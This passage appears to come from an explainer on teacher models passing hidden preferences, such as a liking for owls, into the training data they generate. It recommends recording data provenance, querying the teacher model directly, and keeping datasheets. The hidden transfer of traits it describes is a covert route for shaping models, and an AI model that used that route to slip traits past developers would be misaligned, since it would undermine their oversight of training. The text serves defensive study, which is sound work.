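Developers can also record which model generated each set of training data and test that model directly, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. Testing the model would be much easier than finding its preferences in the numbers. For example, asking the teacher model its favorite animal once would probably reveal its preference for owls. A datasheet could list the model, its base model, its instructions and what the developer rewarded in later training.
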